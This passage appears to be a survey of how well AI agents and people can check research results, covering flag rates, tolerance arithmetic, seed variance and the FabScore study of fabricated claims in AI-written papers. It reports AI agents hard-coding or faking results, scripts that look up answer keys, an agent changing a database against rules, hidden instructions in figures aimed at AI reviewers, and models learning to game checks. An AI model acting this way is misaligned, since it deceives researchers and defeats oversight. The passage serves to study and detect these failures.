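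Predicting from the code alone whether a result will hold seems much harder. *Beyond the Text* (2026) compares ways of checking papers written by AI agents. A code-only audit found most of the inconsistent papers but had a low F1 score, which suggests many false alarms. ReAgent, a system that also ran the experiments, better balanced finding problems against avoiding false alarms. An agent can tell from reading that two settings differ, but it usually has to run the experiment to find out how much the difference matters.

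### What does a flag on an economics article mean?

The largest count of disagreements comes from economics. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a language-model workflow on 4,452 articles from five leading journals, using the articles' published code and data. The workflow repeated the original calculations and flagged discrepancies with the published findings in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices (78%).

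A flag means that the workflow reported a mismatch, not that a person has confirmed an error. The mismatch may concern one number in an appendix and not affect the main finding. The chance of at least one flag also rises with the number of values checked, as it does with repeated tests in the ICML challenge. If an article has 200 numbers and the workflow wrongly flags 0.5% of them, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false flag is 63%.

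Schwartz and colleagues use the reproduction step partly to check whether the workflow has interpreted the original code correctly, so a mismatch can come from an error in either the workflow or the article. They are still improving the workflow, and the appendix calculations are less complete than those for the main articles. To estimate from the 3,460 flags how many articles contain errors, someone would have to check a random sample by hand, as Iversen and colleagues did.

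The workflow also tests how much results depend on single observations. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing one unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. Such a change does not by itself refute an article, because the published calculation may still be correct. An estimate close to zero can also double after a tiny change, so a reader needs to know whether the affected number supports the article's main conclusion.

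### Which refutations are cheap to check?

The cost of checking a refutation depends mainly on whether someone has to repeat the experiment:

| The agent's objection | What a checker has to do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's numbers are inconsistent | Repeat the arithmetic and read the original claim | Low |
| A general claim has a counterexample | Recalculate that one case | Usually low |
| The code differs from the paper | Read the cited lines | Low, but the effect on the result may need a run |
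| Code or data are missing | Search the release and ask the authors | Moderate |
| The experiment crashed or never finished | Find out why | Moderate to high |
| The measured result is different | Check the setup and repeat the experiment | High |

The fourth and fifth rows describe most of what agents encountered at the STAI-X 2026 conference, where Dong and colleagues audited 133 tables and figures from 36 accepted papers before publication. Each paper's authors first filled in a checklist with the command for each result, its expected runtime and anything outsiders could not reproduce. An agent then had 30 minutes to check each result.

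The agent got no fresh output for 85 of the 133 results. A second agent considered the authors' explanations and judged that 68 of those 85 cases (80%) gave no reason to ask the authors for a clarification or repair. Treating every failed run as a refutation would therefore have been unjustified in most cases. Of the 48 results for which the agent did get fresh output, 3 had incomplete or mismatched output that needed attention.

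After human review, 20 issues went to ten teams of authors, and 14 of the issues involved missing code. All ten teams updated their code, and reviewers eventually closed every issue. This is fairly good evidence that the requests were reasonable, but the teams also had a reason to comply, because an unresolved issue would have kept their paper out of the proceedings. Authors in the ICML challenge faced no such pressure, so their agreement that a paper contained an error is more convincing.

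The agent still made mistakes when it checked the authors' replies. It recommended keeping five issues open, but human reviewers closed two of them without needing another reply. In one of the two, the agent had reported a calculation as missing when it was elsewhere in the code, a false refutation that a person can correct by finding one file.

Agents raise fewer objections when they have information from authors, but some of the objections they no longer raise are valid. Dong and colleagues repeated the audit on the ten papers three times with the completed checklists and three times with blank ones. Out of 39 results, the agent called for action on 22, 25 and 21 with the completed checklists, and on 28, 29 and 27 with the blank ones. In one of the runs with a blank checklist, the agent traced a table back to the code that had generated its data and found a threshold that differed from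 the paper's. In all three runs with the completed checklist, the agent missed the problem because it followed the authors' instructions to build the table from saved results.

When an agent completes an experiment and gets a different number from the paper's, a checker can't settle the disagreement by looking up a single file or line. In one case from Huang's study, a paper had reported a value of 571 millielectronvolts for an electronic property of tungsten disulfide, and the agent calculated 429. The agent also supplied a good control by calculating the same property for a similar material, molybdenum disulfide, where it came within 2% of the paper's value. That makes a general fault in its setup unlikely, and laboratory measurements for tungsten disulfide, at 400 to 410, are closer to the agent's value.

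Another of Huang's cases took more work to settle. An agent examined a paper on very small transistors and returned a sweeping "FALSIFIED" verdict. A fresh agent rechecked the analysis, found an arithmetic error and ran further calculations. It concluded that the paper's performance claim was robust for gates 7 nanometres long, marginal at 6 and wrong at 5. A human reviewer with expert knowledge then found that the second agent had misinterpreted one of its own calculations, about atomic vibrations, but the conclusion about the three lengths still held because it rested on other calculations.

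## When is a missed number evidence against the paper?

When an agent finishes an experiment and gets a lower number than the paper's, the paper may be wrong, but several other things can produce the same gap.

| Source of the gap | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|
| A bug in the agent's code | The agent also misses a baseline that others have reproduced, and fixing the bug closes the gap |
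| A setting the paper doesn't state | The authors' code or a reply from them supplies the setting, and using it closes the gap |
| Random seeds | Runs with different seeds spread widely enough to include the paper's number |
| Hardware or software | The same code and seed give different numbers on different machines |
| Selective reporting | Many faithful runs average less than the paper's number, but the best few reach it, or the authors' logs show runs they left out |
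| A real error in the paper | The number appears when the error is in place and disappears when somebody corrects it |

A missed number is the clearest evidence against the paper when it comes from a real error in the paper. Selective reporting is a borderline case, because the method may work but less well than reported. If the paper leaves out a setting, its description is at fault, but the result may still hold. A scaled-down run, like the toy runs in the ICML challenge, can also miss the number because an effect can depend on scale.

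### Settings the paper leaves out

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to reproduce 22 highly cited AI papers and recorded every problem they met. These included ambiguous descriptions of the implementation (12 times), missing experimental settings (6 times), and datasets that differed from the one in the paper (5 times). They recorded an error in the article itself only once, but errors are harder to notice than ambiguities, so they could have missed some.

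*SciCoQA* (2026), a benchmark on mismatches between papers and code, gives some reasons why papers describe their code inaccurately. The person who writes the paper may not have written the code, authors simplify the text to make it readable, and late code changes may never reach the manuscript. The authors' code is therefore often the best place to look for a missing setting.

Without the code, an agent has to guess any settings the paper doesn't report. To guard against a lucky match, it can test each guess on results it didn't use to make that guess. If a learning rate reproduces one row of a table, the agent can keep that rate and run the other rows. If the guess is correct, several of those rows should also match the paper.

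### How much do results vary from run to run?

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much different sources of randomness change results on five tasks, including image classification and sentiment analysis. They changed one source at a time and trained each model 200 times. The choice of which examples went into the training data caused the most variance. The model's random starting weights usually caused less than half as much. Changing the order in which the model saw the data and repeating the search for good settings each had about the same effect as changing the starting weights.

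All this variation together was about as large as the typical improvement a new paper reported over the previous best result. An agent that has to guess how the authors split their data can therefore miss the number without making a mistake.

Those models were small by current standards, but the same problem appears in newer work. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model, changing the seed moved accuracy more than any change to the data or training recipe did. Confirming the largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per condition, and an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

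Scores vary more on small test sets. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models on mathematics benchmarks with 20 seeds each. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points between seeds, and varied most on two benchmarks with only 30 and 40 questions. On the 30-question benchmark, one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. Moving the same model between five computing clusters changed its score by up to 8%.

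Hardware can change a model's output even when the model always picks its most likely next word. Computers round sums slightly differently depending on the order of addition, which can change with the type of GPU or the number of requests handled at once. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that word. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes tests of this on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. An agent usually can't choose the hardware used in the original paper, but it can run the same seed on two machines to see how much the hardware affects the result.

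### The arithmetic of a tolerance

Suppose a method's accuracy follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the agent's single run may fall at most 1 point short of the paper's number. If the authors reported one ordinary run, a faithful rerun fails about 8% of the time:

1. The paper's number and the agent's number vary independently, so the gap between them averages zero and has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71 points.
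2. A shortfall of 1 point is 1 / 0.71 = 1.41 standard deviations.
3. A bell curve exceeds that value 7.9% of the time.

If the authors ran the experiment five times and reported the best run, the failure rate triples:

1. The best of five runs is on average 0.58 points above the method's true average, and it has a standard deviation of 0.33 points.
2. The gap between the paper's number and the agent's therefore averages 0.58 points, with a standard deviation of √(0.33² + 0.5²) = 0.60.
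3. A shortfall of 1 point is only (1 − 0.58) / 0.60 = 0.70 standard deviations above that average, which happens 24% of the time.

The agent can reduce these rates to about 2% and 11% by averaging many runs, but no lower, because those are the chances that the paper's own number was more than 1 point above the method's average.

A standard deviation of 0.5 points is also too low for some benchmarks. If it were 5 points, a faithful rerun of one ordinary run would miss a 1-point tolerance 44% of the time. Single attempts, such as the 76 faithful runs in RECLAIM that missed their targets, are therefore weak evidence about the papers.

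A wider tolerance reduces false refutations but also passes results that should fail. Suppose a paper reports 80.0 for a new method and 78.5 for the baseline, but a scoring bug inflated the new method's number and both average 78.5 when scored correctly. The last column below shows how often a single correctly scored run of the new method would still count as reproducing the 80.0.

| Allowed shortfall | Sound, one ordinary run reported: wrongly rejected | Sound, best of five reported: wrongly rejected | No real gain: wrongly confirmed |
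|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 24% | 55% | 2% |
| 1 point | 8% | 24% | 16% |
| 1.5 points | 2% | 6% | 50% |
| 2 points | 0.2% | 1% | 84% |

No row keeps all three errors low. Salunkhe and colleagues use a 5% tolerance when a paper states none. That would be 4 points here, and with a tolerance that wide, an absent gain would be confirmed almost every time.

### Should the agent match the number or the gain?

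The paper's claim in this example is that the method beats the baseline by 1.5 points, so the agent should run both. Checking only which one scores higher is too weak a test, because with one run of each, a method that adds nothing still scores higher half the time.

A stricter rule requires a gain of at least 0.75 points, half of what the paper claims. With one run each of the method and the baseline, this rule rejects a real 1.5-point gain 14% of the time and confirms a nonexistent gain equally often. With five runs of each, both error rates fall below 1%. Ten runs take a lot of compute when each needs days of training, but no tolerance makes both error rates nearly that low with only one run of each.

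Running the baseline also helps expose selective reporting. If a method is no better than the baseline and researchers compare its best of five runs with a single baseline run, the method will come out ahead five times in six. An agent that runs both the same number of times removes this advantage.

In a study by Hochlehnert and colleagues, missed numbers were good evidence against the original papers. They retested several small reasoning models with the same setup and repeated runs. On one benchmark, many scores fell well below those in the original papers, and the gains several papers had reported from reinforcement learning were within the range of the base model's scores. Some gains survived the stricter test, especially those from training on worked examples.

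Even with many runs, a poor decision rule can miss most real improvements. In simulations, Bouthillier and colleagues declared one algorithm better when it beat the other by about two standard deviations, a typical published improvement. With one run of each, this rule gave about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. Averaging 50 runs with the same threshold cut false positives to below 5% but missed about 90% of the improvements, because most were smaller than the threshold. A rule based on how often one algorithm beat the other across paired runs gave about 5% false positives and missed about 30% of the improvements.

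Gundersen and colleagues separate numbers from conclusions by grading each experiment as identical, consistent or failed. "Consistent" means the numbers differ but lead to the same conclusion. They fully reproduced six papers, and in four of them, no completed experiment gave identical results. A rule that required identical numbers would have rejected all four.

### The agent's own randomness

Rerunning an experiment with a new seed is different from giving the agent the whole task again. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three coding models in two scaffolds and at two randomness settings. They ran each combination ten times on 500 software-repair tasks, 60,000 attempts in total. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the models' randomness to zero didn't remove the variation.

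In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). It then searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other, and it fixed the bug only in the second. An agent's score on a single task can also vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one agent's score on the same task ranged from 0 to 0.679 in three runs.

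If a paper claims that a new agent scores 2 points higher than an old one, a checker needs about nine runs of each to detect the gain reliably, according to Bjarnason and colleagues. Detecting a 1-point gain takes 36 runs of each.

Repeated failures by one agent can also be weaker evidence than they seem. One of the tested agents solved 34% of the tasks per attempt on average. If every task were equally hard and the attempts independent, it would fail all five of its attempts on about 12% of tasks. But it failed all five on 47%, because it kept failing the same tasks. Five failed reproductions by the same agent may all come from one weakness of that agent, so an attempt with a different model would be a better check than a fifth attempt with the same one.

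### Who caused the discrepancy?

The most detailed attempt to trace missed numbers to their source comes from social science. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 economics and political science papers that human experts had verified as fully reproducible. One model extracted a description of each paper's methods and blanked out the numbers in its tables. The agents had to write the analysis using only the description, the data and the empty tables, without seeing the paper, its results or its code. In earlier trials, agents that could see the results often copied them.

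A program then compared the new tables with the originals cell by cell. The best agent, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode scaffold, looks very different depending on the standard:

- It matched 43% of the coefficients to within 2%, in Kohler and colleagues' April 2026 version.
- It got more than 80% to within 1.96 of the paper's standard errors, the usual margin for statistical uncertainty.
- It got the right sign for 91%.

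These shares leave out coefficients that the agent failed to produce. The sign is also the easiest test to pass by luck, since always guessing "positive" would be right for 68% of coefficients. Across the seven combinations of model and scaffold, the agents got the sign right 75% to 91% of the time.

Since experts had reproduced all these results with the authors' code, a mismatch here is poor evidence that a published number is wrong. Many of the largest mismatches weren't real disagreements. For example, the paper gave an amount in dollars and the data were in cents.

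For tables with poor grades, GPT-5.4 compared the agent's code with the authors' code, described each divergence and attributed it to one source. It blamed the largest share on the original papers, mostly because they left out or misdescribed something the code did. Mistakes by the agents came second, and the rest involved missing data, errors in the extracted description or unknown causes.

In one example, the paper didn't explain how the data coded political parties. Democrats were coded as 200, but Claude Code assumed 100, while GPT-5.4 guessed correctly. The same omission can therefore produce a mismatch for one agent but not another.

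Kohler and colleagues tested these attributions by checking 53 divergences by hand, from four short papers they had chosen. They confirmed 49 as real differences (92%), but agreed with the model's attribution for only 33 of those 49 (67%). They were unsure about 10 and disagreed with 6. They agreed in 11 of the 13 cases attributed to the agent and 19 of the 29 attributed to the original paper.

The human labels are uncertain too. Two people separately examined 27 divergences and both accepted all of them as real, but they gave the same answer about the source in only 13 cases (48%), largely because one of them answered "unsure" more often.

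The verdict also depends on which model makes it. Of 334 divergences, GPT-5.4 attributed 32.6% to the agent and Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 44.6%. Their verdicts on whether the agent was at fault differed in 22% of cases. Finding a difference between two programs thus seems fairly reliable, but deciding who is responsible for it is much less so, even with the authors' code, which the comparison requires.

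Kohler and colleagues also ran two agents three times each on 20 of the papers. Between 25% and 32% of the paired coefficients differed from one run to the next by more than 1.96 of the paper's standard errors. The data and instructions were the same each time, so most of this variation probably came from the agents making different choices. When an agent's results vary this much, a single run that misses a paper's number is weak evidence against the paper.

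### How often do people fail?

Human reproducers have the same difficulty. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports 255 attempts to reproduce papers without the authors' code, 93 of which failed even by a fairly forgiving standard. Raff counted a paper as reproduced if at least 75% of its claims held up. For comparisons between algorithms, 90% of the new method's rankings had to match, and Raff checked whether results were within 10% of the reported numbers only as a last resort. A 300-fold speedup was enough to reproduce a claimed 700-fold speedup.

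Those 93 papers aren't necessarily unsound. Raff didn't record why each attempt failed and had no independent evidence about whether the results were right. Looking back, Raff mostly blamed unclear language, missing steps and missing settings, and rarely suspected that a result was false.

The authors' replies support that explanation. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers, and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied but only 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. If replies would have led to the same success rate for those 24 papers, about 19 of the 23 failures among them came from missing information. That estimate may be too high, since authors with sound, well-kept work could be more likely to reply, and a reply may also have encouraged Raff to keep trying.

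Access to code makes a similar difference. Gundersen and colleagues at least partly reproduced 6 of 7 papers that came with code and data (86%), but only 5 of 15 that came with data alone (33%). They spent at most 40 hours on each paper and didn't contact the authors. For five of the ten data-only papers they couldn't reproduce, they got no result to compare, so "inconclusive" would be the right verdict.

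One of Raff's successful reproductions took four and a half years of on-and-off work. Raff suggests measuring how long a paper takes to reproduce instead of sorting papers into reproducible and irreproducible. On that view, an agent that gives up after a day has shown only that it needs more than a day to reproduce the paper.

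## How do these checkers perform on research written by agents?

An agent that writes a paper usually leaves scripts and result files, and sometimes full logs. A checker can then compare a reported number with the file it came from, which is often impossible with human authors' releases. But most of the systems that Ding and colleagues examined came without random seeds or execution traces.

Agents also fabricate results in ways that a rerun does not expose. One example is a submission to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first conference at which AI agents were both the primary authors and the reviewers, with people as co-authors and co-reviewers. The submission reports a success rate of 85.5%, but its evaluation script adds random noise to a fixed rate of 0.85 instead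 of counting successes. Rerunning the script gives a number close to 85.5%, so an agent that only reruns code would falsely confirm the result, with genuine logs to support it.

The author and the checker may also run on the same model, or on two models from one company. The checker may then accept a shortcut for the same reasons the author took it.

### How FabScore checks a paper

Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, built the checker that exposed the 0.85 script. It gives a coding agent a paper and its code, and the agent works through four stages:

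1. It lists every result in the tables and the results section as a separate claim, along with each figure. It skips settings such as batch size, and statements without a number, such as "significant improvement".
2. It reads the code and any stored logs for contradictions with the paper. If reading is enough to confirm or contradict a claim, it stops there.
3. It runs the code for the remaining claims.
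4. It gives each claim one of six verdicts.

The verdict "verified" means that the code or its output supports the claim. "No code files" and "insufficient evidence" are inconclusive. The other three verdicts are kinds of fabrication. In data fabrication, the code uses different data from the paper. In experiment fabrication, it follows a different procedure, and in result fabrication, the paper's number differs from the one the code produced. When several kinds apply, the agent records the one that comes earliest in the experiment.

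"Fabrication" here doesn't imply an intention to deceive. Chen and colleagues had a model sort the 1,174 experiment fabrications by cause. It attributed 45% to simulated or hard-coded values, 24% to incorrectly implemented formulas, and 3.5% to ordinary bugs. Most people would call the last two groups mistakes if a human had made them.

The team ran FabScore on 144 AI-written papers with code, which contained 6,978 claims. The papers' sources include three automated research systems: AI Scientist (2024), MLR-Agent (2025) and FARS (2026).

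| Source | Papers | Claims verified | Claims unsettled | Claims fabricated | Papers with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 30 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81% |
| FARS | 30 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10% |
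| All | 144 | 50.0% | 28.8% | 21.2% | 48% |

The overall fabrication rate of 21.2% depends heavily on which papers are in the sample. The 27 rejected conference submissions contributed half of the fabricated claims, and the 30 papers from FARS contributed about five.

FabScore left more than a quarter of the claims unresolved, even though every paper in the sample came with code. Most of the unresolved claims were from accepted conference papers, which makes those papers look better than they should. Among the claims it resolved, FabScore classified 37% as fabricated in accepted papers and 64% in rejected ones, a smaller gap than the one in the table.

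Chen and colleagues suggest that FARS scored 97.9% because its newer models and its team of specialized agents do better work. FARS may also have copied its numbers carefully from its own result files, which would produce a score close to 100% even if its experiments were badly designed.

### How many fabrications does it miss?

To measure precision, the team drew 30 of the papers at random and recruited six AI researchers. Two of them examined each claim that FabScore had flagged as fabricated, then discussed it until they agreed. They confirmed 142 of the 144 flags, or 98.6%. With that sample size, the true share of wrong flags could be as high as 5%. The researchers could see FabScore's verdict and explanation while they judged, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

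A rate this low is plausible because most flags point to something a person can look up. Only about 21 of the 1,479 fabrications in the full sample were recorded as conflicts between the paper and a fresh run. AuditOwl, which also compares papers with their code, had a similarly low share of incorrect findings.

Chen and colleagues did not measure recall, since finding every fabrication in a paper by hand takes too much work. But they ran FabScore on the same 30 papers with a different coding agent, and comparing the two runs gives a rough limit on recall.

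| Coding agent | Claims flagged | Confirmed by people | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 144 | 142 | 98.6% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 337 | 270 | 80.1% |

People confirmed 270 fabrications that Codex found, so the 30 papers contain at least that many. Claude Code found 142, so its recall is at most 53%. Its recall is lower if it caught some that Codex missed, or if both missed others. However, each agent drew up its own list of claims, and Codex may have counted one flaw several times by dividing some results more finely. The 53% limit is therefore an estimate, and counting distinct flaws instead of claims would give a better one.

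If Claude Code missed as much in the other papers, about 40% of the 6,978 claims would be fabricated, and it would have marked the extra ones as verified or unsettled. No person checked the verified claims, so FabScore's false confirmation rate is unknown. Claude Code reached some of the verified verdicts by reading stored output without running anything. In Dong's audit experiments, checking reports against their logs caught none of the 25 cases in which the report, the results file and the log all contained the same wrong result.

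Codex had a different weakness. In 54 of its 67 unconfirmed flags, people thought the evidence was too thin to say either way, so Codex should have answered "insufficient evidence". PaperRepro made the same mistake when it scored papers it couldn't run as irreproducible.

Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full study because they considered precision critical. Whether that is the better choice depends on how much harm a false alarm does. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes this trade-off for OpenAI's automatic code reviewer. The value of reporting a finding is the chance that it is right times what it saves, minus the effort of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm.

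Codex raised 193 more flags than Claude Code, and people confirmed 128 more, so about two-thirds of the extra flags were right. If a correct flag saves two hours, checking any flag takes half an hour, and a false alarm wastes another hour, each extra flag saves about half an hour on average, and Codex is worth using. But if a false alarm means publicly accusing somebody of fabrication and takes ten hours to put right, each extra flag loses about two and a half hours on average.

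### Known errors in AI-written economics papers

Recall is easier to measure on papers with known errors. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured recall this way in economics, where they had used AI to produce 1,000 papers on the effects of government policies. They wrote CRED, a codebook of the errors such papers can contain, and built a benchmark that measures how many known errors a model detects.

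They give the example of a paper whose researchers say they downloaded data from the US Census Bureau, used a certain kind of regression, and found an increase of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. A checker should be able to verify each part of that statement, including where the data came from, but FabScore would examine the data's origin only if it affected a number in the results.

About 18 months before the September 2026 report, the best models detected around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 they detected about five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol detected 99%. The lowest cost of detecting half the errors fell by a factor of about 90 within a year.

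The 99% comes from papers with a single error, and recall falls when a paper contains several. Papers written by agents can contain many. In the FabScore sample, those with any fabrication had 21 fabricated claims on average, although one hard-coded metric can account for a whole table of them. The benchmark also covers only the kinds of error in the codebook, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott expect to revise as they learn of other kinds.

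The team measured precision on a different model, Codex 5.5 high, by having an expert judge whether its findings were valid. They chose that model because it had the highest recall at the time. Its precision can't be combined with the 99%, since a newer model may detect more errors partly by flagging more of everything, as Codex did on the FabScore papers.

FabScore therefore has a precision figure but no recall figure, and no precision figure accompanies the best recall on CRED. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the models' stated confidence too poorly calibrated for deciding which papers can go without human review, and Nadgir and colleagues found much the same for agents on CORE-Bench.

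### What reviewers miss when they read only the text

Many AI-written papers will go to a reviewer that reads the manuscript but doesn't run any code. FabScore found 1,027 fabricated claims in Agents4Science papers, and the conference's AI reviewers had raised concerns about only 13.8% of them. They noticed about half of the data fabrications but only a tenth of the experiment fabrications, which are far more common. Of the 49 reviews that caught a fabrication, most had spotted a contradiction within the paper, and about two had noticed a mismatch between the paper and its code.

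Human reviewers have the same difficulty. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) turned eight award-winning ICML 2025 papers into outlines and had six research systems write papers from them. An automated conference review accepted 10 of the 37 manuscripts it considered. The team then asked for three human reviews of each accepted manuscript, and 59% of the reviews it received reported fabricated or unsupported claims.

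That 59% is a share of evaluations, so it doesn't give the share of manuscripts with fabrications. The reviewers knew that AI had written everything, which may have made them more suspicious. Nobody reran the experiments. Most of the systems used older models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, so newer ones may do better.

The breakdown by system suggests that reading a manuscript is a poor way to detect fabrication. CycleResearcher generates text and never runs experiments, so any new experimental result in its manuscripts is invented. Yet reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 33% of their evaluations of its work, the lowest rate of any system with an accepted manuscript. The rate for Agent Laboratory, which does run code, was 59%. These samples are very small, and a manuscript that reports no experiments has no results to invent.

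The automated reviewers agreed with people about which of the ten manuscripts were sounder (correlation 0.77), but much less about overall ratings (0.29). They may be able to rank manuscripts by soundness even if they score the whole group too high.

### A society of agents that review each other

Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a preprint platform, led a much larger study with colleagues from many institutions, *A Society of AI Scientists*, which appeared in November 2026. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, reports that 936 agents belonging to 35 human laboratories produced 936 studies with code and data in twelve weeks. Most of the studies involved training or testing small language models, so their subject is close to that of the machine-learning papers in RECLAIM.

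The agents reviewed each other's work, and one laboratory founded a journal that handled 1,408 reviews for a total of $52.65. In a test, the journal's text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. They then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, even though those versions disclosed the limitation. The journal's editor, also an agent, said such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

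These referees objected to 69% of broken drafts (11 of 16) and 63% of corrected ones, so an objection is almost no evidence that a draft is still broken. The 69% alone would have made the referees look fairly useful. The repeated objections also penalize authors for disclosing a limitation, since a text-only referee would have less to object to in a draft that hid it.

Reading the code worked better. When the referees were offline because credits had run out, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes:

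- a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key
- a prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover
- a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer

The editor's warning prompted another agent to audit a paper it had submitted. The agent withdrew the paper because benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

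### Running the criticisms

A guest editor at the same journal tested 276 of the referees' criticisms by turning them into scripts and running them on the data that the authors had deposited. Criticisms can be tested this way only when a study's data and code are available.

| Referee's criticism | Scripts run | Headline conclusion overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

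About half of the major criticisms overturned the conclusion when tested. If the conclusions that survived were sound, rejecting a paper on an untested major criticism would have been wrong about half the time. Ignoring all the criticisms would have left many bad conclusions in place. The referees' division into major and minor was somewhat informative, since major criticisms were more than twice as likely as minor ones to overturn the conclusion.

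Several criticisms can apply to the same paper, so these rates don't give the share of papers that are wrong. The rates also depend on the scripts, because one that tests a criticism badly can overturn a sound conclusion.

Other agents in the study had audited headline findings by recomputing them from the saved output files, and reproduced every claim they tested. Both results can be true, because a number can match its file exactly and still not support the conclusion, for example if the answers had leaked into the test. In agents' research, the paper and the files often come from the same run, so a perfect match is easy to achieve and mainly shows that the author copied its numbers correctly.

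According to Maier, the agents were weakest at interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect. Agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. One group plotted thousands of errors from a service that was rejecting their requests and described the pattern as a "collapse" of self-improvement. FabScore could easily have verified the numbers in such a plot, because the code did produce them, and its rules exclude any statement without a number.

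*A Society of AI Scientists* also compared 202 of the agents' studies with human preprints. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) describes the agents' research as more rigorous than that of humans. The rating came from two Gemini models, which read the full texts without the authors' names and scored the agents' studies about two points higher out of ten for experimental rigour. Gemini was a sensible choice because about two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude.

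But the judges saw only text. Elsewhere in the study, all 21 text-only judge configurations failed a sanity check that used text with scrambled words. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating its own results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human papers. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that this laboratory's process works than that agents are rigorous in general.

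### Do models go easy on their own family's work?

A model checking work by a model from its own family could give it better marks, or could miss errors because both models make the same assumptions. Measurements by Trębacz and colleagues bear directly on missed errors. They tested OpenAI's code reviewer, which used the same underlying model as its code writer, GPT-5.1-Codex, on known bugs in code written by Codex and by people. The reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in the human code at every limit on thinking time they tried, and lowering the limit reduced the share it found more on Codex's code.

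Shared blind spots would explain this, but so would harder bugs. If a model has already fixed its obvious mistakes, only subtle ones remain, and any reviewer would find those difficult. Testing a reviewer from another company on the same bugs would separate the two explanations. If it also had trouble with Codex's code, the bugs are probably harder. If it did equally well on both sets of bugs, Codex has trouble reviewing its own work.

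The test also can't detect the worst blind spots, the kinds of mistakes that both the earlier and newer review models overlook. Its bugs came from the earlier model's comments that were confirmed by people, so it includes no bug that the earlier model missed.

In everyday use, the difference looked small. Developers made a change after 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written by Codex and 53% of its comments on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both, but note that the rate of changes is only a proxy for effectiveness. Developers may also be less willing to revise code they didn't write, or may check it less carefully.

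FabScore's papers would allow a better test of whether checkers favour research written by their own developer's models. The MLR-Agent papers come from agents running Claude, Gemini and an OpenAI model, and the 30 papers that people examined include one by each on the same task. Claude Code flagged less than half as many claims as Codex overall, so a low count on Claude's papers would not by itself show favouritism. A gap between the two checkers that grows when the author is Claude and shrinks when it is an OpenAI model would suggest favouritism, but testing for that would take many more than three papers.

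### How much does agreement between agents add?

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* includes an extreme case, from customer service, of a grader that was consistent but often wrong. A model judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it repeated an evaluation, but matched the benchmark's own scoring in only 56.2% of cases. In 11 episodes, an agent had changed a customer database in a way the rules forbade. The judge passed at least 10 of them, even when it was given the rules, and a stronger judge passed 6. A simple program that compared the changes with the expected ones caught all 11.

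Separate reviewers can share assumptions too. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, summarizes Yue Shen's account of entering a protein-design contest with a team of agents. Shen reported that making one agent the reviewer helped but did not guarantee correct work, because the agents made the same assumptions. Maier likewise attributes shared blind spots among the 936 agents to many of them running on the same few model families. Both accounts are observations rather than measurements, but they fit the results from code review.

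Using different model families should help, since the GPT, Gemini and Claude graders that Peng and colleagues tested made mostly different mistakes. Torres also describes MoltJournal, a preprint server for agents, which draws its review panels from different families where it can. But Peng and colleagues' graders only had to decide whether work met fixed requirements. Models from different families may make more of the same mistakes when they judge what a result means, because they have learned from much of the same scientific writing.

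Incentives can also produce agreement. MoltJournal's agents earn the right to publish by writing reviews that an editor considers adequate, which rewards reviews that sound competent even if the reviewer ran nothing. Torres reports that people have hidden instructions in published figures to steer AI reviewers. During training, an author model can also learn what its checker overlooks. Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for signs that Codex is learning to game or avoid its own checks.

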